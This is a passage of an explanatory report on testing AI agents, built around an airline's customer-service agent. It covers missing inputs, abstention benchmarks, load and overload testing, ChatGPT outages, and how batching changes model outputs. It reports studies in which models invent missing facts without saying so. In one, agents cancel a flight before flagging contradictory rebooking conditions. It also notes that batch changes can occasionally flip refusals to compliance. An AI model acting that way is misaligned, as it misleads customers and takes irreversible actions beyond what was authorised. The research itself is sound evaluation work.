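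To find such defaults, the tester sends the same application with the field absent, then empty, then set to a real zero, and checks what reaches the model each time. If all three arrive as zero, the model can't distinguish a good record from a failed request, and retraining won't fix that. The software has to keep "unknown" separate from zero all the way to the model.

In a language model's prompt, the equivalent is a placeholder that the software failed to replace with the customer's details, or a mention of an attachment that never arrived. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of prompts with such gaps. It did invent material in about one case in 16, so the airline's software should itself check for unfilled placeholders before sending the prompt.

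### Fading a feature out

Engineers sometimes remove an input, or feature, on purpose because it costs too much to store or because privacy rules forbid its use. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this in the models that choose which advertisements to show. Removing a feature used to require a specially scheduled retraining, with a cycle of three to six months. The new system instead withholds the feature from a growing share of requests, typically another 1–2% each day, so at 2% a day it is gone after 50 days.

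Meta continually trains the models on new data during this time. The system records the inputs as the model received them, including the gaps, and uses those records for training. It avoids a separate retraining for each removal.

To limit the damage, engineers first run an A/B test to choose a safe fading speed, and the system can fade only features they have designated. It monitors prediction error and business results throughout, and can automatically pause or reverse the fading if either passes a preset limit. Staff can also reverse it by hand. Reversing the fading restores the original inputs immediately, without retraining.

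In a live comparison, removing 50 important features all at once lowered performance by 0.83% during the rollout, while fading them out lowered it by 0.37%. Some of this advantage probably arises because a steadily fading feature is still present in half the requests on average, which alone could roughly halve the loss. Abrupt removal also caused a sudden drop that took 7 to 10 billion additional training examples to recover from, while fading caused no such delay, which is better evidence that the models adapt.

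By 2026, Meta had faded 275 features in 14 batches, avoiding an estimated 140 retrainings and cutting yearly infrastructure costs by about 15%. Di and colleagues caution that a model may still need full retraining when a faded feature interacts strongly with others. Fading is a low-risk way to test how much a live model depends on an input, because the tester can stop at the first sign of harm. It doesn't show what happens when a feed fails suddenly, so the airline would still need to test abrupt removal in a copy of the system.

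### Questions with a missing premise

A language model can also receive a clear question that lacks a fact needed to answer it. For example, someone might say that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and ask how much to give their dog, without mentioning the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 unanswerable questions, some made by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. It counts a reply as *abstention* if the reply avoids a definite answer, for instance by admitting uncertainty or asking for details.

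In one study of 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, the rate at which models declined to answer unanswerable questions ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions to nearly zero on a set of medical ones. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Two open models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it, although they answered more of the answerable questions correctly. Their written reasoning often mentioned the uncertainty, but they still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to say that a problem is unsolvable.

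Training that rewards only correct final answers is a likely cause, because every problem in such training has an answer. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, tested this with 274 problems that each lacked a necessary fact. They scored each reply as follows:

| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Invents the missing fact without saying so | 0 |
| States an assumption and gives a definite answer | 25 |
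| Declines to answer | 50 |
| Gives a formula that contains the unknown | 75 |
| Asks for the missing fact | 100 |

The small open model Qwen3-8B fell from 23 points to 9 after training that rewarded only correct answers. It reached 52 when about 30% of the training problems lacked a fact and the reward followed the ranking in the table, but its score on ordinary school mathematics fell by 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5 scored 20. This is an average, not a rate, but it implies that GPT-5 invented the missing fact without saying so in between one-fifth and four-fifths of its replies.

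Permitting a model to abstain can make a large difference. Tong and colleagues added a line to each prompt telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The version of Qwen3-8B trained only on correct answers then abstained on 74% of one set of unanswerable problems. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the older model GPT-4o answered all 100 questions that came without supporting evidence, but none once it was instructed to abstain in such cases. However, a model that refuses every question would also get a perfect result on that test.

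Testers therefore need an answerable version of each question for comparison. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct option. ChatGPT Astra, which looked the most cautious, abstained on 63% of the questions even when the correct option was there. Removing that option raised the models' abstention rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models. The airline should measure how much more often its agent abstains when the refund rule is missing, because a high abstention rate alone may mean the agent is turning away customers it could help.

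The answer format also matters. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents data files and multiple-choice questions about biology, then deleted the evidence for the right answer. Agents running on Claude models reported in only 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, and in 84% of those runs they still chose the original answer. In one run, the agent noted that a gene was not in the data, then chose it as the only remaining option. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit these agents got for such answers, without lowering their accuracy on complete data.

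Those agents could often answer from memory, since they got 83% of the questions right with no data. Deleted evidence can also survive elsewhere. Zhang and Li had to rewrite every file because stored summaries would still have shown the original values. If the airline hides a refund deadline from its agent, it should check that the deadline doesn't also appear in a cached answer or an old email.

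### Truncated documents and absent search results

When the airline's software cuts a long policy document to fit the model's input limit, the cut leaves no visible gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document. Models did worse when fewer pieces were missing, so they may struggle to notice one clause lost from a 40-page policy. A program can detect the loss more reliably, for example by checking that the document's last line has reached the prompt.

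*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested the effect of missing search results by removing the passages that supported the answer from a searchable collection. With a search that partly relied on similarity of meaning, the model refused to answer 76.7% of the questions and gave an unsupported wrong answer to 12.8%. With a search based on exact words, the figures were 82.8% and 8.3%. The model answered the rest correctly despite the missing passages. The exact-word search probably led to fewer wrong answers because repeated failed searches suggest that the information isn't there, while a search by meaning still returns related passages when the right one is absent.

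Losing search altogether can matter less if the model learned the subject in training. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do* quotes a *Nature* report in which the share of false claims in GPT-5's answers about people and places rose from 0.8% to 1.4% without web access. But GPT-5 also got 39% of academic citations wrong without web access. An airline's refund rules are more like the citations, because the exact details matter and may not have been in the model's training data.

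The wording of the conversation also affects abstention. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models on claims that the search results neither supported nor contradicted. The open model Gemma abstained 31.9 percentage points less often when an earlier reply from the assistant had confidently stated the claim. When the user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss abstained 41.3 points more often, perhaps because the user had asked it to confirm something it couldn't. The airline should therefore test the same data gap both at the start of a conversation and after the agent has given a wrong answer.

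### Agents that act on incomplete instructions

An agent that guesses missing information may act on the guess. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 office and programming tasks and removed different kinds of information. A run succeeded if the agent finished the task without breaking any of its rules.

| Instructions | Finished the task | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% |
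| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context missing, such as which file to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Rules missing, such as which data are off limits | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row shows that the agents almost never stopped to ask what was allowed. It doesn't show disobedience, because an agent can't follow a rule it hasn't been given. The share of finished tasks didn't reveal this problem.

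How often the agents asked questions depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools. Across all kinds of gap, including ambiguous instructions, agents asked a question in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The researchers never replied, but they estimated that full answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and only from zero to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions and worst when information was missing or ambiguous, so the airline can't choose a model for incomplete requests by its score on complete ones.

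An agent also has to ask about problems with a request before it acts. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), seven models cancelled a customer's flight and only then pointed out that the conditions for rebooking contradicted each other. A test that checks only the final message could count this as a success because the agent reported the problem. The airline can connect the agent to a dummy booking system, send it a rebooking request without the new travel date, and check the log to see whether it asked for the date before cancelling the old flight.

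## Heavy load: delay, capacity and overload

A load test changes how many requests arrive and how fast, without altering their content as noise and gaps do. When a storm grounds an airline's flights, for example, thousands of customers may write to its AI agent within minutes, and an agent that does well in quiet periods may reply very slowly or fail. The test shows how many requests the system can answer in time, what happens to the others, and how long the system takes to recover.

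### How a language-model server spends its time

A language model processes a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt, which is fairly quick because it can process many tokens in parallel. Then it generates the reply one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. *Astrolabe* (Da and Kalyvianaki, 2026) explains that computing speed usually limits the reading stage, while memory speed limits generation.

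The server stores intermediate results for each token it has processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. These results, called the *KV cache*, take up more memory on the graphics processor (GPU) as the conversation gets longer.

Generating text for one customer at a time would waste most of a GPU's capacity. The server therefore computes a group of requests together, called a *batch*, and produces one token for each of them at every step. When one reply is complete, a waiting request takes its place. Larger batches use the hardware better but make each step slower. (They can also change the answers slightly.)

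Memory use is hard to plan because nobody knows how long a reply will be. If memory runs out, the widely used serving program vLLM interrupts the newest request in the batch, deletes its stored results and recomputes them later. This *preemption* creates extra work just when the server is busiest. Da and Kalyvianaki measured preemption on a cluster of 12 GPUs that could handle about 31.5 requests a second within its time limits. At 32 requests a second, an existing method of distributing requests among the GPUs led to about 1,800 preemptions, and their method led to about 300. Their method estimates the length of each reply, picks two servers at random and uses the one with the shorter predicted delay. Always choosing the server with the shortest predicted delay would be worse in a sudden burst, because many requests would go to the same one.

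### Measures of speed

*Time to first token* is the delay between sending a request and receiving the start of the reply. It includes any time in the queue and the time to read the prompt. *Time per output token* is the average interval between tokens after that. A reply of n tokens therefore takes

total time = time to first token + (n − 1) × time per output token

If the first token takes 0.8 seconds and each later one takes 0.03 seconds, a 201-token reply takes 6.8 seconds. If only the time to first token rises, the likely cause is a queue or longer prompts. If the time per output token rises too, the batches may have become too large. For an agent, the total time usually matters most, since it can't use a tool call until the whole call has been generated.

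Testers also report the 99th-percentile response time, the time within which 99% of requests finish, because an average hides the slowest ones. If the airline's agent makes six model calls for each customer, about 6% of customers will have at least one call among the slowest 1%, assuming slow calls occur independently.

*Goodput* is the rate at which a server completes requests within a stated time limit. A server that completes ten requests a second, four of them too late, has a goodput of six requests a second. If every reply is late, goodput is zero, even if the server is working at full speed and reports no errors.

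### Queueing arithmetic

Little's law relates the average number of requests in a system, L, to the rate at which they arrive, λ, and the average time each one spends there, W:

L = λW

Little's law holds for any system in which requests don't pile up indefinitely, regardless of their lengths or the order in which the server handles them. NVIDIA's *AIPerf*, a guide to its load-testing tool, gives an example with 100 simultaneous users. The server produced 22,500 tokens a second in replies of 500 tokens, or 45 replies a second, and each reply took 2.1 seconds on average. Multiplying 45 replies a second by 2.1 seconds gives about 95 requests in progress, close to the 100 users. A large mismatch would suggest that the test had lost some requests or measured their times wrongly.

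The law also explains how a slow server runs out of memory. At 8 requests a second and 6.8 seconds each, the airline's server holds about 54 conversations at once. If the response time doubles, the server has to hold about 109, even though requests arrive at the same rate.

A simple formula from queueing theory predicts the delay. If a server can complete μ requests a second on average, the mean time in the system, including waiting, is

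W = 1 / (μ − λ)

For a server with capacity for 10 requests a second, this gives:

| Requests arriving per second | Mean time in the system | Mean number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 s | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 s | 4 |
| 9 | 1 s | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 s | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 s | 99 |

Raising the load from 8 to 9.5 requests a second, an increase of less than a fifth, makes the delay four times as long. At 10 or more requests a second, the queue grows for as long as the load lasts. An airline that sees half-second replies at 8 requests a second may therefore overestimate how much more load the system can handle.

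The formula makes three assumptions that do not hold for real AI traffic: requests arrive independently at random, the server handles them one at a time, and processing times follow an exponential distribution, in which very long times are rare.

Processing times can vary much more than the formula allows. In *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) had a model summarise the same papers many times, and most summaries ranged from 25% shorter to 38% longer than the typical one for that paper. The variation between different tasks is far greater. NVIDIA (2026) examined 230 long sessions of coding and office agents and found that the typical input grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The server can reuse stored results for much of this text, but it still has to keep them in memory.

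A more general result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, shows how much this variation matters. It still assumes one request at a time but allows any distribution of the processing time S:

W = 1/μ + λE[S²] / (2(1 − λ/μ))

Suppose that 95% of requests take 0.05 seconds and 5% take 1.05 seconds. The average is still 0.1 seconds, so the capacity is still 10 requests a second. But at 8 requests a second, the mean time in the system is 1.25 seconds instead of 0.5, because many short requests wait behind a long one.

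Batching also breaks the formula, because μ is no longer fixed. An extra request adds little delay when the batch has room and a lot when memory is full. Arrivals come in bursts too, since one customer's message can trigger several model calls. The formula helps show why delay rises steeply near capacity, but the airline has to measure where that happens on its own system.

### Ramp, spike, soak and recovery

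In a *ramp test*, the tester raises the request rate in steps and holds each step long enough to see whether the delay settles. Reddy and colleagues did this on a machine with eight GPUs, running each rate for ten minutes. At 2.4 requests a second, the time requests spent in the queue kept rising throughout the run, which showed that they were arriving faster than the machine could finish them. A tester who uses shorter steps can miss this, because if the load exceeds capacity by 0.1 requests a second, the queue grows by only 12 requests in two minutes, which looks like chance variation.

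A *spike test* raises the request rate abruptly, as a storm would. Many cloud systems add servers automatically when demand increases, but a new server has to load the model before it can handle requests, which may take minutes. The test shows whether the existing servers can handle the demand until then.

A *soak test* applies an ordinary or fairly high load for many hours or days. It is meant to find problems that build up slowly, such as logs that fill a disk or a program that never releases some of its memory.

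An *overload and recovery test* deliberately exceeds capacity, then returns to the normal load and measures how long goodput takes to recover. Suppose the airline's server can complete 10 requests a second and receives 15 a second for five minutes. By the end, 1,500 requests are waiting. If the load then drops to 8 a second, the server clears the queue at 2 a second, which takes 12.5 minutes. If the load drops only to 9.5 a second, clearing the queue takes 50 minutes.

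If customers give up after 30 seconds, the effect is worse than those figures suggest. The queue reaches 300 requests, or 30 seconds of work, one minute into the overload. It doesn't fall below 300 again until ten minutes after the overload ends, even though requests then arrive at only 8 a second. For those 14 minutes, the server completes 10 requests a second for customers who have already left, so goodput is zero.

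### Building realistic traffic

The best starting point is recorded traffic, with personal details removed. It preserves the timing of requests and the way long prompts, long replies and follow-up questions occur together. Tools such as AIBrix's *Benchmark and Workload Generator* can replay recorded traffic or create a chosen load pattern. The records may not include a storm, so the airline could simulate one by mixing in many conversations about cancelled flights.

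Repeating a small set of questions makes a server look faster than it is, because it can reuse stored results from earlier requests with the same beginning. Reddy and colleagues switched this reuse off so it wouldn't distort their measurements. The airline should leave it on, since its real requests all begin with the same standing instructions, but the customers' messages in the test should vary as much as real ones do.

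The traffic should also pass through the same login system, router, document search and safety filter as real requests. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 14 July 2026 a routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too little of the available capacity, causing about 40 minutes of errors. A test that sent requests directly to the model servers could not have found this problem.

The timing of the test program's requests can matter even more. Suppose the program sends one request a second for ten minutes, and the server normally replies in 0.1 seconds but freezes for one minute. If the program waits for each reply before sending the next request, it sends nothing during the freeze. It records one reply of 60 seconds and about 540 normal ones, so the 99th percentile reply time is still 0.1 seconds.

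Real customers would have kept writing during the freeze. A program that sends requests on schedule, without waiting for replies, has 60 requests delayed by the freeze, for between 1 and 60 seconds each. A tenth of all requests are slow, and the 99th percentile delay is about 55 seconds. Engineers call the waiting program's mistake *coordinated omission* because the program leaves out measurements when the server is slow.

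Simulating a fixed number of users causes the same problem. In NVIDIA's example, at most 100 requests could be open at once. If the server had slowed down, the users would have sent fewer requests, so the test could not have produced a growing queue. The guide still treats the absence of errors as a sign of reliable service under load. Waiting is realistic within one conversation, because an agent needs each reply before it can take its next step. A good test therefore starts new conversations on a fixed schedule and lets each one wait for its own replies.

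### MLPerf as a public load test

The industry group MLCommons runs MLPerf Inference, a set of public speed tests in which companies use the same models and must meet the same accuracy targets. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a record 30 organisations submitted results to the September 2026 round. For the first time, one test covered a whole chain, from document search to answer writing, much like the airline's.

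Many of the models run in two scenarios. In the offline scenario, all requests are available from the start and only total speed counts. In the server scenario, requests arrive at random times and the system has to meet limits on delay. The difference between the two results shows how much capacity the system loses by meeting those limits. Wccftech reported that in the September 2025 round, NVIDIA's GB300 system running DeepSeek-R1 generated 5,842 tokens a second per GPU offline, but only 2,907 in the server scenario. By April 2026, the figures for the same hardware had risen to 9,821 and 8,064. Better software had therefore cut the loss from half of the offline capacity to less than a fifth.

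In the September 2026 MLPerf Inference round, the best server result per processor for DeepSeek-R1 was 5.7 times that of a year earlier, and the best result per processor for a model that handles images and text had nearly tripled in six months, according to MLCommons figures in electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026). Capacity measurements go out of date quickly at this pace, so the airline should repeat its ramp test whenever it changes its hardware or serving software.

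A newer series, MLPerf Endpoints, measures speed at several numbers of simultaneous requests. MLCommons (2026) shows only the points that companies measured, without a smooth curve between them, because a curve could suggest speeds that no system reached and hide sudden increases in delay. In a provisional result from November 2026, NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system generated over ten times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 when each user received at least 50 tokens a second on average. But a tenth of requests took over 4.7 seconds to produce their first token, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300. An airline that needs a first token within three seconds couldn't run the new system at that load.

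Digital Matters points out that companies tune their systems for MLPerf Inference, so an ordinary installation may be much slower. The tests measure the highest speed at which a system still meets its limits. They don't show what happens above that speed, or whether the system recovers.

### Retry storms

Software usually repeats a failed request, which works well when the failure was brief and affected few requests. Under overload, the repeats add to the load that caused the failure. Suppose the airline's phone app tries up to three times to reach the agent, the agent tries each model call up to three times, and the library that sends the call also tries up to three times. If the model server is down, one tap on a phone leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to it.

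The multiplication is much weaker when only some attempts fail. If each attempt fails with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of attempts is

(1 − p²⁷) / (1 − p)

Retries raise the average number of attempts per request to 2 when half the attempts fail and to about 9.4 when nine in ten fail. A test with a low error rate will therefore miss a retry storm.

Retries can keep a system down after the original fault has gone, which engineers call a *metastable failure*. Suppose the server can process 10 attempts a second and normally receives 8 requests. A one-minute network fault makes every request fail, and each caller makes three attempts, so the server receives 24 attempts a second when the network comes back. Most of them time out in the queue and their callers try again, which keeps the load at about 24 a second even though the network is working. The server spends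 much of its time on attempts whose callers have stopped waiting.

The same system would recover by itself if it normally received fewer than 3.3 requests a second, since even three attempts at each would stay within capacity. At 8 a second, it needs a limit on retries. If retries can add at most 10% to the number of requests, the load can't exceed 8.8 a second. Engineers also let only one layer retry, make callers wait a random and increasing time between attempts, and use *circuit breakers*, which temporarily stop calls to a failing service.

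To test for a metastable failure, the airline can run a copy of its system at normal load, block the model for one minute, and see whether goodput recovers after the block ends. It should repeat the test at several loads, since a system may recover when traffic is light but not when it is heavy. The simulated customers have to retry as real ones do, or the test won't reproduce a retry storm.

### ChatGPT outages in 2026

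On 20 April 2026, some users could not log in to or use ChatGPT between about 7:18 and 9:00 AM Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) traced the outage to the system that checks whether a user may send a request. A temporary fault behind that system showed that it had too little spare capacity. Retries, caching and routing then increased the overload and prevented a smooth recovery.

Some users also had to log in again. OpenAI later planned to stop such faults from triggering unnecessary logins, which suggests that the logins added work to an already overloaded system. To restore service, engineers gradually moved traffic to healthier servers, undid changes that had increased traffic, and made the login system keep stored results for longer so that it would send fewer requests to the servers behind it. The login system had recovered by 8:20, but the whole service took another 40 minutes. Nothing in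 OpenAI's account suggests that the language models were short of capacity, so a load test of the models alone would have missed the weakness.

An outage on 3 February shows more clearly how a failure can outlast its cause. OpenAI (2026) had released a faulty setting that caused login errors, although the change had passed tests in a separate environment. Engineers disabled it at about 1:01 PM, and most regions recovered within minutes. In one region, retries had overloaded other systems and slowed the distribution of settings, including the correction. Full recovery took until 3:05 PM. OpenAI promised circuit breakers against such retries, and after the April outage it again listed better circuit breakers among its improvements.

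One week after the February outage, the model servers themselves ran short. Demand for GPT-5.2 on paid plans exceeded capacity for about 105 minutes because some servers had not returned after an earlier reallocation. OpenAI (2026) refused some requests, switched off certain retries and added servers. Some servers it borrowed from another group were incompatible and caused further errors, so emergency capacity also needs testing before anyone relies on it.

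### Responses to overload

A system that receives more requests than it can handle can make them wait, refuse some, send some to a smaller model, or give shorter answers. Suppose the airline's server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 12 a second for ten minutes. The table shows the minimum amount of waiting, refusing, rerouting or shortening this overload would require if each method were used alone, assuming that the smaller model needs a quarter as much computing and that computing time is proportional to answer length.

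| Response | Effect on customers |
|---|---|
| Queue every request | 1,200 requests pile up, and the last customer waits two minutes |
| Refuse the excess | One customer in six gets an immediate refusal |
| Use a smaller model for some | 22% of customers get the smaller model's answer |
| Shorten every answer | Answers are 17% shorter |

In practice the airline would have to go somewhat further, because delay is already long when the load equals capacity.

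Queueing suits short bursts of requests. When the overload lasts, the queue needs a maximum length so that the server doesn't accept requests it can't reach before the customer gives up. If the server handles 10 requests a second and customers give up after 30 seconds, the queue should hold fewer than 300 requests.

Refusing some requests, or *load shedding*, protects goodput for the rest. It works best if the system refuses requests early, before it has spent time reading the prompt, and chooses sensibly which ones to refuse. The airline would probably want to finish a half-completed rebooking before it accepted a new question about baggage. Serving software has begun to support such choices. llm-d (2026), an open-source project, added priority and fairness controls in October so that bursts of requests from agents don't crowd out urgent ones. A load test should also check that the system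 refuses requests only when it has to. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrongly rejected requests from users of its programming tool Codex with the standard code for "too many requests". If the safety filter can't keep up, the system must not skip it to save time.

A smaller model answers everyone, but some answers may be worse. It also has to be running already, because loading it during the overload takes time and takes memory from the main model. The airline should give both models the same refund questions and compare their rates of wrong refunds. It might then use the smaller model for baggage questions and keep refund questions on the main one.

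An overloaded system can shorten its answers without changing the model. BeLLMan, a controller that Reddy and colleagues built at Microsoft, monitors the time between tokens, which rose earlier than the other delays as load increased. When that time passes a threshold, the controller estimates each new answer's length and adds an instruction to write a summary with an exact, smaller word count. The reduction starts at 5% and rises to at most 20%.

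The researchers tested the controller with the open model Gemma-3 summarising technical papers, in a 22-minute run that peaked at 2.5 requests a second. The controller cut total response time by up to a factor of eight. During the congested period, the server completed 19% more requests and used 25% less energy. The typical answer was only 8% shorter while the controller was active.

This small cut had a large effect because the peak exceeded the machine's capacity of 2.4 requests a second by only about 4%. If computing time is proportional to answer length, making answers 8% shorter would raise capacity to about 2.6 requests a second, just enough to stop the queue from growing, and the maximum cut of 20% would raise it to only 3.0. When the researchers raised the peak to 3.5, a queue formed despite the controller, though delays were much shorter than without it.

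The loss of quality appeared small. A second model compared each summary with one from the run without the controller, and the median similarity was 87% while the controller was shortening answers and 88% while it was not. But the comparison did not measure correctness, and a median gives little information about the worst cases. The researchers also set the controller's thresholds using the same traffic pattern on which they then tested it, so it may do less well on unfamiliar traffic. They consider shortening impractical for programming tasks. For an airline, a shorter answer could give the refund rule but leave out the exception that applies to the customer, so the overload test should check the content of the answers as well as their speed.

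## Whether load changes the answers

Load tests usually measure speed, and the people who run them tend to assume that a busy server gives the same answers as an idle one. According to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), MLPerf's traffic generator has one mode for accuracy, which runs the whole set of questions, and another for speed, which needs only a sample. A good accuracy score therefore doesn't show how accurate the answers were during the speed run.

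The same prompt can get a different answer on a busy server because the arithmetic changes slightly with batch size. Extra traffic can also expose a fault, such as software that sends requests to the wrong servers.

### From rounding to a different answer

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the result can depend on the order. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

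(1230 + 4) + 4 → 1230 + 4 → 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) → 1230 + 8 → 1240

In the first order, rounding removes each 4 separately, while the second order adds the 4s together first, and their sum is large enough to change the third digit. Many language models run on 16-bit numbers that are precise to only two or three decimal digits, so such differences are very common.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how load affects the order of addition. To produce one token, a model computes a huge number of sums, each with thousands of terms. With a large batch, there are enough sums to keep every GPU core busy, so each core can add up whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds their partial results at the end, which changes the order of addition.

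The operations that generate text normally don't depend on the unpredictable order in which the cores finish, though engineers often blame that order for varying answers. An identical batch gives an identical result every time, but a customer can't predict how many other people are writing at the same moment. Their messages don't leak into her answer, since the batch affects only how the GPU adds up her own numbers.

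The resulting differences are tiny and usually don't matter, because the most likely token is far ahead of the others. Occasionally two tokens are nearly tied, and a tiny difference can change which one is ahead. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs of one question that produced the same text up to a certain word. In one run, the model then gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model always picked the more likely token, so the two texts differed from there on.

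One changed word can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them at six a second. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most pairs differed again almost at once. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

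Both birthplaces are correct, so a count of changed texts greatly overstates the problem. A tester needs to know how often the substance changes.

### How often the substance changes

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *DETENT*, sent 1,319 school mathematics problems to two open models at three levels of load: 8 problems at a time, 64 at a time, and all of them at once. They used SGLang, a common serving program, with its standard settings.

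| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 (60%) | 484 (37%) |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 (2.5%) | 16 (1.2%) |
| Accuracy, 8 at a time | 93.7% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy, 64 at a time | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| Accuracy, all at once | 94.0% | 94.6% |

Accuracy hardly changed, and the Qwen model even scored highest under the heaviest load. Changes in the order in which numbers are added seem to turn right answers into wrong ones about as often as the reverse. Still, a customer may get a wrong answer on a stormy afternoon, when load is heavy, to a question that the agent would have answered correctly the night before.

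An agent's actions can change too. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that 2 of 188 requests for a tool call (about 1%) produced a different call when the batch changed. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show whether the changed calls would have done harm.

Judgements about documents may be more sensitive. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, asked the open model Gemma 4 31B whether documents met given requirements, with eight requests in progress at once. Over repeated runs, the text varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the verdict on 5. Suzuki also sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, and 12 of them changed at least one verdict. Most of these rejected or ignored the setting that switches off random word choice, so batching explains at most part of the variation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with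 random choice off. Its text varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's interface but on only 2 through Amazon's. Test results from one provider may therefore not hold for the same model through another.

Long chains of reasoning have more places to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on a set of competition mathematics problems with 12 combinations of batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across those combinations. But that problem set is very small, and the standard deviation was only about 1 point on a larger set of 500 problems. The experiment varied the hardware as well as the batch size, so load alone may have a smaller effect.

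### Features that leave the average unchanged

Companies turn on features that make a server faster. *Prefix caching* reuses stored results when prompts begin the same way. *Chunked prefill* reads a long prompt in pieces. In *speculative decoding*, a quick method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them. None of these features would change the answer if the arithmetic were exact, so a team typically reruns a benchmark, sees the same accuracy and approves the change.

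Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, tested seven such features on a small Qwen model with 3,380 questions. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point every time, but each feature changed whether the answer was right on 1.47% to 1.78% of the questions. On one math problem, the server without prefix caching gave the correct answer, 26, in all three runs. With caching on, the text was the same for almost half its length, then had one extra word, and the reasoning after that ended at 13. Other problems changed from wrong to right, and overall accuracy moved by 0.02 points.

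Rane also sent the same questions to the unchanged server in a different order. Reordering them alone changed the outcome on 1.72%, about as many as any feature did. Ordinary traffic arrives in a different order every day, so the features add no measurable variation beyond what customers already get.

Storing the KV cache in 8-bit numbers changed the outcome on 3.36% of questions, twice as many, while accuracy rose by 0.13 points. Compared with one of the baseline runs, 63 wrong answers became right and 61 right answers became wrong. A company that checked only accuracy would have concluded that this change was harmless too.

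The seven features changed 4.5% to 6.5% of outcomes on the hardest mathematics set, where solutions are long, but less than half a percent on a general-knowledge test with short answers. These results come from one small model on one consumer GPU, so the airline can't assume the same rates. Its agent's long rebooking conversations are probably affected more than its short replies about baggage limits.

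### Refusals

If a batch can change a model's answer to a mathematics question, it might also make the model comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Kadadekar (2026) tested this in several stages in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, and the first result looked worrying. In three small models, changing the batch altered 0.51% of the safety labels, such as whether the model had refused, but only 0.14% of the labels on ordinary questions.

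Most of the apparent changes were grading errors. The program that graded the answers sometimes labeled a reworded refusal as compliance. A human reviewer read 63 suspected changes and judged 17 to be genuine, which lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%. That figure is also rough, because one person did all the reviewing.

An extension to 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more often than others (the ratio between the two rates was 0.94). Rates ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training didn't predict which models were fragile. How often a model's text changed at all was a better warning sign, and it had a correlation of 0.91 with changes in refusal.

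The evidence is mixed on whether answers shift towards refusal or compliance. In the extension, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. In another experiment, which varied which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance. That experiment showed no overall effect, but it could have missed one smaller than 4.7 percentage points. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

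Kadadekar reran 55 suspected cases on the serving program vLLM, and 22 labels changed again. With *batch-invariant* computation, which adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, none of the 22 changed. This is evidence that rounding caused these changes, though all three models were small and the test used only one type of server.

### The price of identical answers

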